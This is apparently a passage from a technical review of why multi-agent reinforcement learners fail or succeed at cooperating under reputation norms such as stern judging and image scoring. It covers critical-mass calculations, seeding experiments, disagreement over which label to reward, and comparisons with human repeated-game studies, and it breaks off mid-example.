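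Smit and Santos's learning rule credits each donation to the recipient's last action as donor, which is also the action that determined the recipient's current label. This partly offsets the difficulty that the delay between costs and benefits should have added for their agents in the one-sided game.

The 2021 and 2026 studies are harder to compare. Geng and colleagues' agents observed their own reputations, explored much less by the end of training and, in the main image-scoring run, had fewer choices to learn. Any of these differences could have helped them cooperate, but because the studies differ in several settings at once, the table can't show which mattered most.

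### A direct comparison of learning algorithms

A newer experiment, which Chiva Gil (2026) describes in *Reputation As a New Route to Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, comes closer to isolating the learning method. It placed 500 Q-learners in a Prisoner's Dilemma with public reputations assigned by a central norm. The agents saw their own reputations as well as their partners'. The populations learned to discriminate and reached cooperative outcomes under stern judging and simple standing, but fell into mutual defection under image scoring, shunning and a norm that labels everyone bad.

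The failure under image scoring agrees with Smit and Santos's 2023 result and is a reason to interpret Geng and colleagues' main run cautiously. Image scoring did not sustain cooperation in either experiment when Q-learners could choose how to treat bad partners, but it did when the researchers fixed that choice in advance.

Chiva Gil then kept stern judging and compared four learning algorithms at benefit-to-cost ratios from 2 to 8. Two, ordinary Q-learning and SARSA, updated after each experience. Q-learning uses the highest value available for the next action, while SARSA uses the value of the action the agent actually takes next. The other two learned from batches, one by averaging the updates and the other by applying them in sequence. With sequential updates, an estimate changes more when the agent has used the corresponding action more often.

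The choice of algorithm affected how readily the population reached cooperation. Chiva Gil found that random variation in the updates helped, as did making the size of an update depend on how often an agent took an action, as in the sequential version. Stability analysis gives the same result for all these algorithms because its conditions contain only the payoffs, the norm and the error rates. The comparison shows that much of the outcome depends on how agents learn, even when cooperation is equally stable.

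Chiva Gil concludes that reputation systems work substantially better for learning agents than the 2021 and 2024 studies reported. The evidence so far is a three-page summary of doctoral research, which presents the results as curves and omits the learning rate, discount factor and exploration rate. It supports the conclusion that the 2021 failure isn't general, but it isn't detailed enough to estimate precisely how much each setting contributed.

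### One deep learner among fixed players

Larger learning systems don't always solve the problem. Lin and colleagues tested deep reinforcement learning, which replaces the table of estimates with neural networks. They placed one learner in a population whose members followed either simple standing or stern judging and never changed their behaviour. The learner chose how much to donate and sent signals that affected other players' reputations.

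Because the other players were fixed, the learner's reward could be compared with a full-cooperation reference. The study's own method reached 99% of that reference. It models how other players respond to reputations and uses that model to calculate how a change in the learner's behaviour would affect its later reward. The method learned these responses from public observations and did as well as a version with direct access to the other players' rules.

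Four established methods did much worse. Three were standard algorithms for choosing continuous quantities (DPG, DDPG and TD3), and the fourth, LR2, adjusted rewards according to reputation. In every test where good play required responding to circumstances, all four settled on constant behaviour, giving everyone the same response.

This experiment shows that a learner can fail to use reputations even when every other agent follows a fixed cooperative rule, but it doesn't measure how much cooperation a population of deep learners would reach. Part of the difficulty may be that a learner that always cooperates has little to gain from learning whom to refuse. In the earlier example with 2% assessment errors, a discriminator earned only 3% more than an unconditional cooperator. A learner that always defects, however, has a great deal to gain from learning whom to help.

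## Why can defection win when cooperation is stable?

A learner gains a great deal from a good label among discriminators, but nothing among habitual defectors, who don't reward it. Which behaviour earns more therefore depends on what the other agents already do, and defection can win if too few of them discriminate when learning begins. Anastassacos and colleagues explain their result similarly, arguing that reputations turn the Prisoner's Dilemma into a game like the Stag Hunt, which has a good and a bad equilibrium, and that their learners end up in the bad one.

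### How reputations create a Stag Hunt

In the Stag Hunt, two players each choose between hunting a stag, which takes both of them, and gathering food alone. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, use a version in which players who hunt together get 2 each, a player who hunts alone gets less than 1, and a gatherer gets 1 whatever the other player does. Both hunting and both gathering are equilibria, meaning that neither player can gain by changing its choice alone. Unlike in a Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does best by matching the other.

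Under stern judging, a player who meets a good partner faces this kind of choice. Helping lowers the player's payoff by 1 and earns a good label, while refusing leaves the payoff unchanged and earns a bad label. In the two-sided game, the label lasts for one encounter and affects the player's payoff only if the next partner is a discriminator. The table shows how each choice changes the player's payoff over the two encounters when b = 5 and c = 1. It leaves out the effect of the current partner's action, which is the same either way.

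| Player's choice towards a good partner | Next partner is a defector | Next partner is a discriminator |
|---|---|---|
| Help | −1 | 4 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 |

Refusing is safe, like gathering. Helping earns a high payoff if the next partner discriminates but loses 1 if it doesn't. Raising the benefit to 10 increases the payoff of 4 to 9 but changes nothing else, so helping among defectors still loses 1.

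### The critical mass

If a share x of possible partners are discriminators and the rest are defectors, helping a good partner adds 4x − (1 − x), or 5x − 1, on average. This is positive when x is above 20%. For any benefit b and cost c, the average is bx − c, which is positive when x exceeds c/b.

A fuller calculation, which is our own, compares the total earnings of the two types, including the good labels that defectors sometimes get. It assumes stern judging without errors in a large population. Discriminators always have good labels. A defector refuses everyone, so it has a good label only if its last recipient had a bad one. If G is the share of good labels in the whole population and g the share among defectors, then

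$$g = 1-G,\qquad G = x+(1-x)g$$

Solving the two equations gives G = 1/(2 − x) and g = (1 − x)/(2 − x). Over one turn as donor and one as recipient, a discriminator pays c whenever its recipient is good and receives b whenever its donor is a discriminator. A defector pays nothing and receives b when its donor is a discriminator and its own label happens to be good. Their average gains are

$$\text{discriminator: } bx-\frac{c}{2-x}\qquad\qquad \text{defector: } bx\,\frac{1-x}{2-x}$$

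and the difference between them is

$$\frac{bx-c}{2-x}$$

The denominator is always positive, so discriminators earn more than defectors exactly when bx exceeds c. The critical mass is therefore c/b, which is 20% at a benefit-to-cost ratio of 5 and 10% at a ratio of 10. At a ratio of 5, discriminators earn 0.26 less than defectors if they make up 10% of the population and 0.29 more if they make up 30%.

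*Evolution of social norms for moral judgment* (2022) gives a published counterpart that includes errors. Between universal defection and universal discrimination lies an unstable mixture, in which the share of discriminators is

$$\frac{c}{b(\epsilon-u_a)}$$

The term in brackets is how much helping a good recipient, rather than refusing, raises the chance of a good label. Without errors it equals 1, and the formula reduces to c/b. With assessment and execution errors both at 1%, the critical mass rises only to 20.6% at a ratio of 5 and 10.3% at a ratio of 10. At the unstable mixture, both types earn the same, and any small departure grows. The model in *Indirect Reciprocity with Environmental Feedback* (2026), which also tracks the state of the environment, likewise has two stable populations and an unstable mixture over a range of environmental conditions.

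Under this formula, the critical mass is 100% at the stability threshold that Glynatsi and colleagues derived for the benefit-to-cost ratio, so discrimination is worthwhile only if everyone else already discriminates. As the ratio rises further, fewer discriminators are needed, but the critical mass never reaches zero.

Three features of the learning experiments have little or no effect on the threshold. Unconditional cooperators do not change it, because they help partners whatever their labels. At a ratio of 5, a discount factor of 0.99 raises it to 20.2%. An exploration rate of 0.1 raises it to about 22%, because a discriminator then helps 95% of good partners and 5% of bad ones, which makes a good label worth only 90% as much to the discriminator's partners. These figures assume that no agent rewards the bad label, since each one that did would cancel out one discriminator.

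### Basins of attraction and risk dominance

An outcome's basin of attraction is the set of starting points that lead to it. In a large population of only discriminators and defectors, where players copy higher earners, discrimination takes over if the initial share of discriminators is above the critical mass, and defection does if it is below. Defection's basin covers a fifth of the possible starting mixtures when the benefit-to-cost ratio is 5, and a tenth when it is 10.

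An equilibrium is risk dominant if its behaviour is the best choice for a player who thinks the others are equally likely to follow either rule. For discriminators, this requires a critical mass below one half, so b/c must be greater than 2. Ratios of 5 and 10 are well above that threshold. Peysakhovich and Lerer cite results from evolutionary game theory in which large populations with rare mutations end up in the risk-dominant equilibrium, even if another equilibrium would give everyone a higher payoff. By that standard, the learners in the 2021 experiment should have cooperated.

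Peysakhovich and Lerer show how a group can still end up in the worse equilibrium. In their illustration, each player starts with a belief about how likely its partner is to hunt, chooses the better response, and adjusts the belief after seeing what the partner does. If both beliefs start below a critical value, both players gather, see each other gathering, and become even less inclined to hunt. They also trained pairs of selfish learners by policy gradient, a method that raises the probability of actions that have brought more reward. As the payoff from hunting alone fell, the pairs settled on gathering more often.

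Their result supports the mechanism but applies only loosely to the reputation game. With their payoffs of 2 for joint hunting and 1 for gathering, a critical value of 20% corresponds to a lone hunter who gets 0.75, barely less than a gatherer. If the lone hunter got −1, the critical value would be 67%. A ratio of 5 therefore gives a mild Stag Hunt, so the failure of learners in severe ones doesn't by itself explain defection at that ratio.

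### Adding fixed discriminators

If cooperation fails because there are too few discriminators, adding some should help it succeed. To test this at a benefit-to-cost ratio of 5, Anastassacos and colleagues replaced some of the ten learners with agents that always followed the discriminator's rule. They kept stern judging as the norm and trained the remaining learners for 50,000 episodes, five times as long as in the baseline experiment.

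Cooperation rose sharply when seeds made up 20% of the population. The learners then adopted the discriminator's rule, and neither unconditional cooperation nor the reversed rule survived in the long run. Without seeds, most agents still became unconditional defectors, even with the longer training. Seeding did not produce the same improvement under the norm that labels everyone bad, where discriminators have almost nobody to help.

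Most of the increase must have come from learners who changed their behaviour, because the seeds' own donations were too few to explain it. By the formula above, a population with 20% discriminators and 80% defectors would cooperate in only about 11% of decisions.

The location of the jump matches the critical mass of 20%, which falls between one seed and two. A learner in a group of ten has nine possible partners, so one seed makes up 11% of them and two make up 22%. With one seed, a good label brings an average of 0.56 in the next encounter, which is less than the cost of 1, but with two it brings 1.11. Once one learner starts to discriminate, a good label becomes worth another 0.5 to each of the others, which makes it easier for the next to follow. This would explain why cooperation increased suddenly.

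But this is weak evidence for the formula, because the researchers varied the number of seeds at only one ratio. In a group of ten, any threshold between 11% and 22% would put the jump in the same place. Anastassacos and colleagues report that the same proportion was enough in populations of other sizes, which suggests that the share of seeds matters rather than their number. However, they don't derive the 20% from the payoffs, and they suggest that seeds also help by showing which label to reward and by making outcomes less variable.

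Changing the ratio would provide a better test. The table gives the number of seeds that our calculation predicts for a group of ten.

| Benefit-to-cost ratio | Critical mass | Seeds needed | Value of a good label with that many seeds | Value with one seed fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 5 | 1.11 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 25% | 3 | 1.33 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 20% | 2 | 1.11 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 10% | 1 | 1.11 | 0 |

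At a benefit-to-cost ratio of 10, one seed should be enough to raise cooperation well above the 40% that the learners reached without seeds. If two seeds were still necessary, the agreement at a ratio of 5 would look like a coincidence. No published experiment has tested this prediction.

### Where learners start

Seeds never change their behaviour. Smit and Santos tested a weaker intervention, in which some agents began with estimates that favoured the discriminator's rule but could unlearn it. At lower benefit-to-cost ratios, the outcome depended heavily on how many agents started this way. This is the pattern we would expect from the critical mass, since a smaller benefit requires more discriminators at the start.

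They also suggest that norms with equally good stable states differ in the size of the basins that lead to them. The appendix to their paper gives average cooperation over 50 runs at a ratio of 10:

| Norm, within and between groups | Predicted cooperation | Learned cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Stern judging | 97% | 65% |
| Simple standing | 97% | 9% |
| Shunning | 33% | 12% |
| Image scoring | 0% | 10% |

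The figure for stern judging is well below the prediction, although the paper's main text describes the learners as coming close to it. The gap between this result and the 40% from 2021 is therefore smaller than that description implies. If every run either succeeded, with about 88% cooperation because of exploration, or failed, with about 9%, then roughly 70% succeeded.

The result for simple standing is hard to explain by critical mass alone. Simple standing and stern judging differ only in how they judge someone who helps a bad recipient, which neither discriminators nor defectors do deliberately. In a mixture of those two types, both norms therefore have the same critical mass, 10% at this ratio. Yet the learners cooperated no more under simple standing than under image scoring, where the analysis predicts no cooperation.

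The difference must come from behaviour that the two-type calculation omits. Learners also try helping bad partners, and they lose their good label for it under stern judging but not under simple standing. Peysakhovich and Lerer note more generally that strategies nobody plays in any equilibrium can still change the basins of attraction. The critical mass of c/b is therefore a guide to only one route out of defection and doesn't measure the full basin for a population of Q-learners. Chiva Gil's learners reached cooperative outcomes under simple standing, so it doesn't always fail.

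### People in repeated games

People face a similar choice when they play a Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly with the same partner. If the game is likely enough to continue, cooperating until the partner defects is an equilibrium, and so is always defecting. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, had 266 students each play 23 to 77 such games, with a new partner drawn at random for each game. After every round, a computer ended the game with a fixed probability.

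Dal Bó and Fréchette measured defection's basin as the highest probability of meeting a conditional cooperator at which always defecting is still the better choice. This probability corresponds to c/b in the reputation game. The table covers the five versions in which cooperation was an equilibrium. The reward is the number of points each player earned when both cooperated. When both defected, each earned 25.

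| Chance of another round | Reward | Defection's basin | First-round cooperation, first game | First-round cooperation, all games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3/4 | 48 | 0.16 | 57% | 85% |
| 3/4 | 40 | 0.27 | 37% | 61% |
| 1/2 | 48 | 0.38 | 57% | 39% |
| 1/2 | 40 | 0.72 | 54% | 19% |
| 3/4 | 32 | 0.81 | 34% | 26% |

Cooperation fell when the initial share of cooperators was below the critical value. It rose in two of the three versions where the share was above that value. The exception had a basin of 0.38 and an initial share of 57%. Cooperation was risk dominant in the first three versions, but it still declined between the first and last game in three of their nine sessions.

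A later survey, *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016), found a similar result in pooled data on 2,415 people from 15 papers. By the seventh game, 56% of people cooperated in the first round where cooperation was risk dominant and 16% where it wasn't. Cooperation rates were high only where cooperating remained the better choice even for someone who doubted that their partner would cooperate. Economists still disagree about the reasons. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko mention differing beliefs about opponents and attitudes to risk among the proposed explanations.

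People, too, sometimes fail to cooperate when a cooperative equilibrium is available, but they did well when defection's basin was about as small as it is in the reputation game at ratios of 5 and 10. *Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) directly compared people with Q-learners in the same repeated games. Q-learners with standard settings cooperated less than people in all twelve versions of the game, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. In the version where defection's basin was 0.27, people cooperated about 60% of the time and the Q-learners 0.35%.

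These algorithms played one fixed partner and remembered both players' last actions, so cooperation didn't depend on third parties repaying good deeds or on anyone interpreting a label. The comparison suggests that part of the shortfall comes from Q-learning itself rather than from reputations. The shortfall also depends on how the algorithms are trained. When Kasberger and colleagues let them explore much more during training, the algorithms cooperated slightly more than people in the versions of the game with the highest chance of continuing and either of the two higher rewards.

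### Why a higher benefit should help more than it does

Defection can persist because there are two equilibria, but a larger benefit should make it much less likely. Doubling the ratio from 5 to 10 halves the critical mass, yet the 2021 learners reached only about 40% cooperation.

The small population partly explains this. Without seeds, the first discriminators must be learners, and a learner can't be its own partner. At a benefit-to-cost ratio of 5, each exploring discriminator among the other nine adds 0.5 to the value of a good label. Two would only match the cost of helping before discounting, so a learner needs three others, and a self-supporting group has four members. At a ratio of 10, each adds 1, so with discounting a learner needs two others, and the group has three members. In a population of ten, doubling the benefit therefore reduces the number of simultaneous discriminators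 needed by only one.

Getting even three learners to discriminate at the same time may be difficult. In one of Peysakhovich and Lerer's computer games, the stag runs away from the players, and their learners never discovered joint hunting because random exploration rarely brought both players onto the stag at once. Random variation can also help a population escape defection. Geng and colleagues attribute their learners' escape to chance differences between small samples of experience.

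Players who imitate one another face the same obstacle, yet Santos and colleagues' model predicts far more cooperation among ten imitators at a benefit-to-cost ratio of 5 than the learners achieved. The critical mass marks the point at which a good reputation is worth its cost, but we can't infer from it whether an agent that learns only from its own rewards can discover this, or whether the agents will agree on which reputation is good.

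## Do the agents fail to agree on what a good reputation means?

The critical-mass calculation assumed that no agent rewards the bad label, but the learners' setup does not guarantee this. A population can cooperate just as well by helping the players labelled bad. If some agents learn to help players labelled good and others learn to help those labelled bad, each group offsets the incentive the other creates. Defection can then be the best choice for everyone, even when most agents are willing to help players with one of the two labels.

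### Why stern judging works in both directions

Under stern judging, a population can also cooperate by reversing the discriminator's rule, so that everyone helps bad partners and refuses good ones. Anyone who helps a bad partner or refuses a good one gets a bad label, so apart from errors, everyone is labeled bad and everyone helps everyone. A defector who joins this population gets a good label for refusing a bad partner, and the others then refuse to help it. The reversed rule therefore protects cooperation exactly as well as the discriminator's rule does.

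Xu, García and Handfield (2019), in *Cooperation with Bottom-up Reputation Dynamics*, give a formula for checking whether a norm has this symmetry. They write a norm as four verdicts, with 1 for a good label and 0 for a bad one. Let v₁ and v₂ be the verdicts on helping and refusing a good recipient, and v₃ and v₄ the verdicts on helping and refusing a bad one. Swapping the meanings of the two labels changes the norm as follows:

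$$(v_1,\,v_2,\,v_3,\,v_4)\;\rightarrow\;(1-v_3,\,1-v_4,\,1-v_1,\,1-v_2)$$

The formula leaves stern judging, (1, 0, 0, 1), unchanged. It turns simple standing, (1, 0, 1, 1), into (0, 0, 0, 1), a norm that gives a good label only for refusing a bad recipient. Simple standing is therefore not symmetric, and neither are image scoring and shunning.

Under simple standing, a population that used the mirror-image rule would cooperate only half the time, because players who helped a bad partner would be labelled good and others would then refuse to help them. Its members would also do better to defect, since refusing a bad partner earns the same label as helping one and doesn't reduce their payoff. Simple standing can therefore sustain cooperation only with players labelled good.

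Both conventions appear in practice under stern judging, among Santos and colleagues' imitators as well as Smit and Santos's learners.

### How opposing conventions cancel out

Let D be the share of an agent's possible partners who favour the good label, minus the share who favour the bad one. Unconditional cooperators and defectors count towards neither. Replacing a bad label with a good one wins help from the first group and loses it from the second, so it is worth bD in the next encounter. Under stern judging, an agent gets that good label by helping a good partner, at a cost of c, or by refusing a bad partner, at no cost. If the agent gives full weight to the next round, its best choices are these:

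| Value of D | With a good partner | With a bad partner | Resulting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above c/b | Help | Refuse | Discriminator |
| Between −c/b and c/b | Refuse | Refuse | Unconditional defector |
| Below −c/b | Refuse | Help | Mirror image |

With a discount factor γ, the thresholds become c/(γb) and −c/(γb). When everyone favours the good label, D is 1 and discrimination is worthwhile if γ > c/b. Geng and colleagues derive the same condition for Q-learners under all of the leading eight norms when agents always see their partners' reputations. For their restricted version of image scoring, in which agents see a reputation with probability q, the condition is γq > c/b. Disagreement over labels therefore weakens the incentive to discriminate in the same way as hiding reputations, and a D of 0.5 has the same effect as hiding half of them.

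In our own example, an agent has nine possible partners, as in a population of ten, and each partner is equally likely to use any of the four rules: the discriminator, its mirror image, unconditional cooperation and unconditional defection. The table shows how often one label leads the other, and what the agent should then do.

| Partners by which one label leads | Probability | Best rule at b/c = 5 | Best rule at b/c = 10 |
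|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19% | Defect | Defect |
| 1 | 33% | Defect | Help those with the leading label |
| 2 or more | 48% | Help those with the leading label | Help those with the leading label |

D therefore starts outside the defection zone with a probability of about 0.48 at a ratio of 5 and 0.81 at a ratio of 10. If every partner who responded to labels favoured the same label, these probabilities would be 0.98 and 0.998. So disagreement could be a large obstacle at the start of learning, and a higher benefit would shrink this obstacle by narrowing the zone.

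These figures describe what would be advantageous against one random set of partners. They don't forecast the share of runs that end in cooperation, because the partners are also learning and D changes as soon as they revise their rules. Agents in the same population also face different values of D because no agent partners with itself, so the best rule for one may not be the best for another.

The probabilities also depend on the exploration rate and the discount factor. When these are 0.1 and 0.99, the probabilities fall to 0.24 at a ratio of 5, where a lead of two partners no longer quite covers the cost of helping, and to 0.48 at a ratio of 10, where a lead of one no longer quite does. The probabilities also assume random starting rules, since the 2021 agents' starting estimates are unknown.

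### Does an asymmetric norm solve the problem?

At a benefit-to-cost ratio of 10, Smit and Santos found 65% cooperation under stern judging and 9% under simple standing. If disagreement over labels were the main obstacle, learners should cooperate more under simple standing, where only one convention can last.

Our example suggests one reason, which is that under simple standing only a lead for the good label produces cooperation. Learners can still try the mirror-image rule, and each one that does cancels out a discriminator. With nine random partners, the chance of a large enough lead for the good label is 24% at a ratio of 5 and 41% at a ratio of 10, half the figures for stern judging. A factor of two is still far too small to explain the difference between 65% and 9%.

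Another experiment ranked the norms the other way round. Ren, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, placed 400 deep reinforcement learners on a square grid, where each played its four neighbours. At payoffs equivalent to a benefit-to-cost ratio of about 4, stern judging produced no cooperation, simple standing 47% and image scoring 53%. Simple standing and image scoring both give a good label for any act of cooperation, which may make the label's meaning easier to learn. But these agents kept the same neighbours, so they could also respond to how each neighbour had treated them. Comparing norms therefore doesn't clearly show how much the labels matter.

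### Rewarding agents for how they would treat themselves

Anastassacos and colleagues tested the label problem more directly when they tried to make defection less attractive. They added what they call an introspective reward, based on how an agent would fare against a copy of itself:

$$R_i = \alpha U_i + (1-\alpha) S_i$$

Here, Uᵢ is the agent's payoff from the actual encounter, and Sᵢ is its payoff from an imagined encounter with a copy of itself that has the same label. The imagined encounter changes no one's reputation. At a benefit-to-cost ratio of 5, an agent gets 4 from the imagined encounter if it would help its copy and 0 if it would refuse.

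This reward favours cooperation but doesn't favour either label. A discriminator labelled good would help its copy, and so would a mirror-image player labelled bad, which helps bad players and refuses good ones. Consistent with this incentive, nearly 90% of the agents' rules were conditional at a ratio of 5 and an α of 0.6, meaning that they helped one label and refused the other. Cooperation still reached no more than 75%, because agents sometimes split between the two conventions.

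The paper is inconsistent about what α means. In the formula, α is the weight on the actual payoff, so α = 1 would be ordinary learning. The text calls α the level of introspection and says that at α = 1, introspection overwhelms the signal from the environment, leaving cooperation at about 50%. Ordinary learners barely cooperated at this benefit-to-cost ratio, so the text's definition fits the results better, and the printed formula probably has the weights reversed. The paper also reports that cooperation peaks at α = 0.8 but later treats 0.6 as the optimum.

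On either reading of 0.6, cooperation can raise an agent's reward without any help from other agents. If the imagined game has a weight of 0.6, helping one's copy adds 2.4 to the reward, and helping an actual partner subtracts 0.4. If the weight is 0.4, the figures are 1.6 and 0.6.

Even a small disagreement noticeably reduces cooperation. Under stern judging without errors or exploration, discriminators always have a good reputation and mirror-image players always have a bad one, so each camp helps only its own members. The next table, also our own calculation, shows the result for ten agents who each follow one of these two rules. The third column gives the share of a player's partners who are in its own camp minus the share who are in the other.

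| Sizes of the two camps | Cooperation | Net support for a member of the larger camp | That member's best choice at b/c = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 100% | 1.00 | Keep its rule |
| 9 and 1 | 80% | 0.78 | Keep its rule |
| 8 and 2 | 64% | 0.56 | Keep its rule |
| 7 and 3 | 53% | 0.33 | Keep its rule |
| 6 and 4 | 47% | 0.11 | Defect |
| 5 and 5 | 44% | −0.11 | Defect |

One dissenter among ten agents lowers cooperation by a fifth. When the camps are nearly equal, defection earns a higher real payoff, which fits the researchers' observation that the split sometimes lets unconditional defectors back in. When the camps are unequal, members of the smaller one would gain by switching, so a nine-to-one split should not last if agents learn from their real payoffs. The introspective reward may slow this switching because it gives a dissenter credit for helping agents like itself.

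Anastassacos and colleagues also combined introspection with a few fixed discriminators. With α at 0.6, seeding 5% of the population produced at least 90% cooperation at a ratio of 5, whereas seeding alone had required about 20%. The introspective reward already made cooperation attractive, so the seeds probably helped mainly by showing the other agents which label to reward. The 5% result presumably comes from a population larger than ten, since 5% of ten agents is half an agent.

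A newcomer can also learn a convention from others who already follow it. Lin and colleagues gave the signals in their experiment no built-in meaning, and their learner worked out from the fixed players' responses which signals counted as good. Learners that all start together have no existing convention to learn from.

These experiments show that disagreement over labels can hold cooperation back once agents are inclined to cooperate, but not that it caused the original failure. Without seeds or introspection, most of the 2021 learners became unconditional defectors rather than splitting into two cooperative groups. Disagreement could have promoted defection earlier, while the agents were still forming their rules, but the published results do not separate this effect from the other causes of defection. Smit and Santos's results also show that learners can often agree on a label without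 any fixed agents.

### When agents must also learn the norm

So far, a central observer has assigned the labels. Anastassacos and colleagues also ran a decentralised version in which a randomly chosen third agent judges the two players after each encounter. Agents learn to choose each player's label based on that player's action and the partner's reputation, but get no reward for judging well. They must therefore agree on how to assign labels as well as how to respond to them.

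Without seeding or introspection, the agents quickly learned to defect unconditionally. Labels then did not affect payoffs, so the agents had no reason to learn an informative norm. Seeding half of the population with fixed discriminators produced only 30% cooperation among the learners. Introspection alone worked better than seeding, but the agents' rules remained uncoordinated. Combining 50% seeding with introspection at α = 0.6 raised cooperation to 80%.

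In this combined experiment, the agents settled on image scoring and the discriminator's rule about 75% of the time. The researchers call this combination a stable equilibrium, although image scoring normally gives agents a reason to stop discriminating. The result probably depends on the fixed agents and the altered reward, so the convention may not survive without them.

Players who imitate one another also struggle to maintain a norm. Xu and colleagues let each player choose one of four action rules and one of sixteen norms, and had players judge the partners they had just met. At a benefit-to-cost ratio of 5, cooperation in small populations was only 7% of the best level under an imposed norm, and in populations of more than 50 it was about 3%. Cooperation did not come close to that level even at much higher ratios.

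The agents can fail to agree on a norm because a player's own norm has almost no effect on its payoff. In a population of discriminators that use stern judging, a player with a worse norm earns about as much as everyone else, so chance can spread that norm through the whole population, and defectors can then take over. When Xu and colleagues allowed only stern judging and simple standing, which differ in a single verdict, cooperation recovered to 85% of the best level. It fell to 46% when they added shunning and to 36% when they added image scoring instead.

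But disagreement over norms can't explain why the 2021 learners cooperated less than imitators in the baseline comparison, because stern judging was imposed on both.

### Learning reputations without fixed cooperators

Later methods have produced cooperation from learned reputations without any seeds. Ren and colleagues' agents learn both how to act and how to rate their neighbours on a scale from 0 to 1. Each agent's reward is

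$$\beta r + (1-\beta)\,P\,r$$

where r is its payoff from the game, P is its reputation and β sets how much of the payoff is independent of reputation. With β at 0.5, an agent with the lowest reputation keeps half of its payoff and an agent with the highest keeps all of it. The agents learned to give defectors average ratings below 0.1, while cooperators averaged around 0.75 or more.

The ratings start without meaning, but the reward formula favours high ratings because they increase any positive payoff. This solves part of the coordination problem in advance. At payoffs equivalent to a benefit-to-cost ratio of 11, agents cooperated 95% of the time even when reputation did not affect their rewards. At a ratio of 4.3, they cooperated 98% of the time when reputation affected their rewards and never when it did not.

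Song, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning*, removed this help. Their agents learned ratings and actions entirely from game payoffs, at a benefit-to-cost ratio of only 1.7. They shared their ratings with neighbours and remembered their last two encounters with each partner. Ten agents on a network with a few highly connected members reached 73% cooperation.

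Cooperation depended on the agents' initial ratings, which were on a scale from −1 to 1. It was 73% when everyone started at 0, 56% at −1, and 38% at 1. Cooperation also fell to 40% with 30 agents and 34% with 60, after the same amount of training. Song and colleagues suggest that gossip takes longer to cross a larger network, so ratings converge more slowly.

When every agent shared ratings with every other, the population learned a convention unlike any of the standard norms. Ratings depended on the help a player had received rather than on whether it had helped anyone. A player's rating fell by about 1 when its partner helped it and rose by about 1 when its partner refused. Agents helped partners with ratings above −0.3 and refused those below −0.6. Two players who start at 0 therefore help each other, drop to −1, refuse each other, return to 0 and repeat the cycle.

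Song and colleagues call this convention an equilibrium, but their worked example considers only a player who deviates once and then returns to it. Under the same rules, a player who always refuses would receive 0.5 in every second round, while a player who follows the convention would receive only 0.2. Agents can therefore agree on what reputations mean in a way that does not protect cooperation from defectors.

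### Letting one learner choose the norm

A central authority would remove disagreement over norms, but it would still have to find a good one. In *Learning social norms of cooperation under limited observability*, a workshop paper from May 2026, Pires, Chiva Gil and Santos train a single deep reinforcement learner to choose the norm for 100 players who imitate one another. The benefit-to-cost ratio is 10. At each step, the learner sees a sample of recent encounters and picks one of sixteen norms. Its reward is the level of cooperation that follows.

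When the learner observed only one encounter, it did about as well as choosing norms at random. Observing more encounters generally helped, because the learner could better infer which action rules the players were using. Even with many observations, it achieved less cooperation than keeping stern judging or image scoring throughout.

The players in this experiment could be unconditional cooperators, unconditional defectors or discriminators. Pires and colleagues leave the mirror image of the discriminators' rule to future work, so their players never had to agree on which label to reward. Populations that started with few discriminators still tended towards universal defection, and seeing more encounters did not help the learner prevent it.

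## Can a learner tell that cooperation is repaid later by someone else?

Under stern judging, an agent that helps a good partner gives up some reward immediately and gets its return in the next encounter, usually from a different agent that responds only to the helper's label. Linking the two is a credit assignment problem, which means working out which earlier action caused a later reward. A Q-learner can do this if it gives enough weight to the next encounter and its table includes its own label. The 2021 learners gave the next encounter plenty of weight, but it is unclear whether their tables included their own labels, which may determine whether they could learn the link.

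### The value of cooperating for a learner that looks ahead

Geng and colleagues calculate what cooperation is worth to an agent in a population of discriminators who all have good labels. Each agent sees its partner's label with probability q and otherwise assumes that it is good. Suppose an agent meets a good partner, chooses once between cooperating and defecting, and then follows the discriminator's rule. It can expect these payoffs:

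| Choice now | This encounter | Next encounter | Every later encounter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | b − c | b − c | b − c |
| Defect | b | (1 − q)b − c | b − c |

By defecting, the agent saves c but gets a bad label. The next partner refuses to help if it sees that label and helps if it doesn't. Meanwhile the agent helps this next partner, who is good, and so regains its own good label. From then on the two rows are the same. The choice therefore makes a difference of c now and qb one encounter later, and a learner multiplies the later amount by its discount factor γ:

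$$Q(\text{cooperate})-Q(\text{defect})=\gamma q b-c$$

Geng and colleagues derive this gap for their restricted version of image scoring, but the payoffs in the table are the same under stern judging. When agents always see labels, q is 1 and the gap is γb − c. With c = 1, it takes these values:

| Discount factor | Gap at b/c = 5 | Gap at b/c = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.1 | −0.5 | 0 |
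| 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 3.5 | 8 |
| 0.99 | 3.95 | 8.9 |

The 2021 learners had a discount factor of 0.99, far above the thresholds of 0.2 and 0.1 at which cooperation becomes worthwhile, so short-sightedness alone can't explain their defection. In Geng and colleagues' own simulation, where agents missed a tenth of the labels, the gap was only about 3.5, and those agents still learned to discriminate.

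A high discount factor makes the gap small in relative terms, because each estimate adds up rewards over a long future. At a ratio of 5, the value of cooperating among discriminators is 400 and the value of defecting once is 396.05, so the learner has to detect a difference of about 1%.

A bad label lowers the value of both actions by qb, the help that the agent can expect to lose in the current encounter, so the gap between them is the same whether the agent's own label is good or bad. A discriminator therefore never needs its own label to decide what to do, but a one-step Q-learner needs that label in its table to discover that cooperation pays.

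### Leaving the agent's own label out of the table

In one example, a single learner interacts with fixed discriminators, all with good labels, and the benefit of cooperation is 5 times its cost. The learner's reward in each encounter depends on its current action and on the label it earned in the previous encounter.

| Learner's current label | Reward if it cooperates | Reward if it defects |
|---|---|---|
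| Good | 4 | 5 |
| Bad | −1 | 0 |

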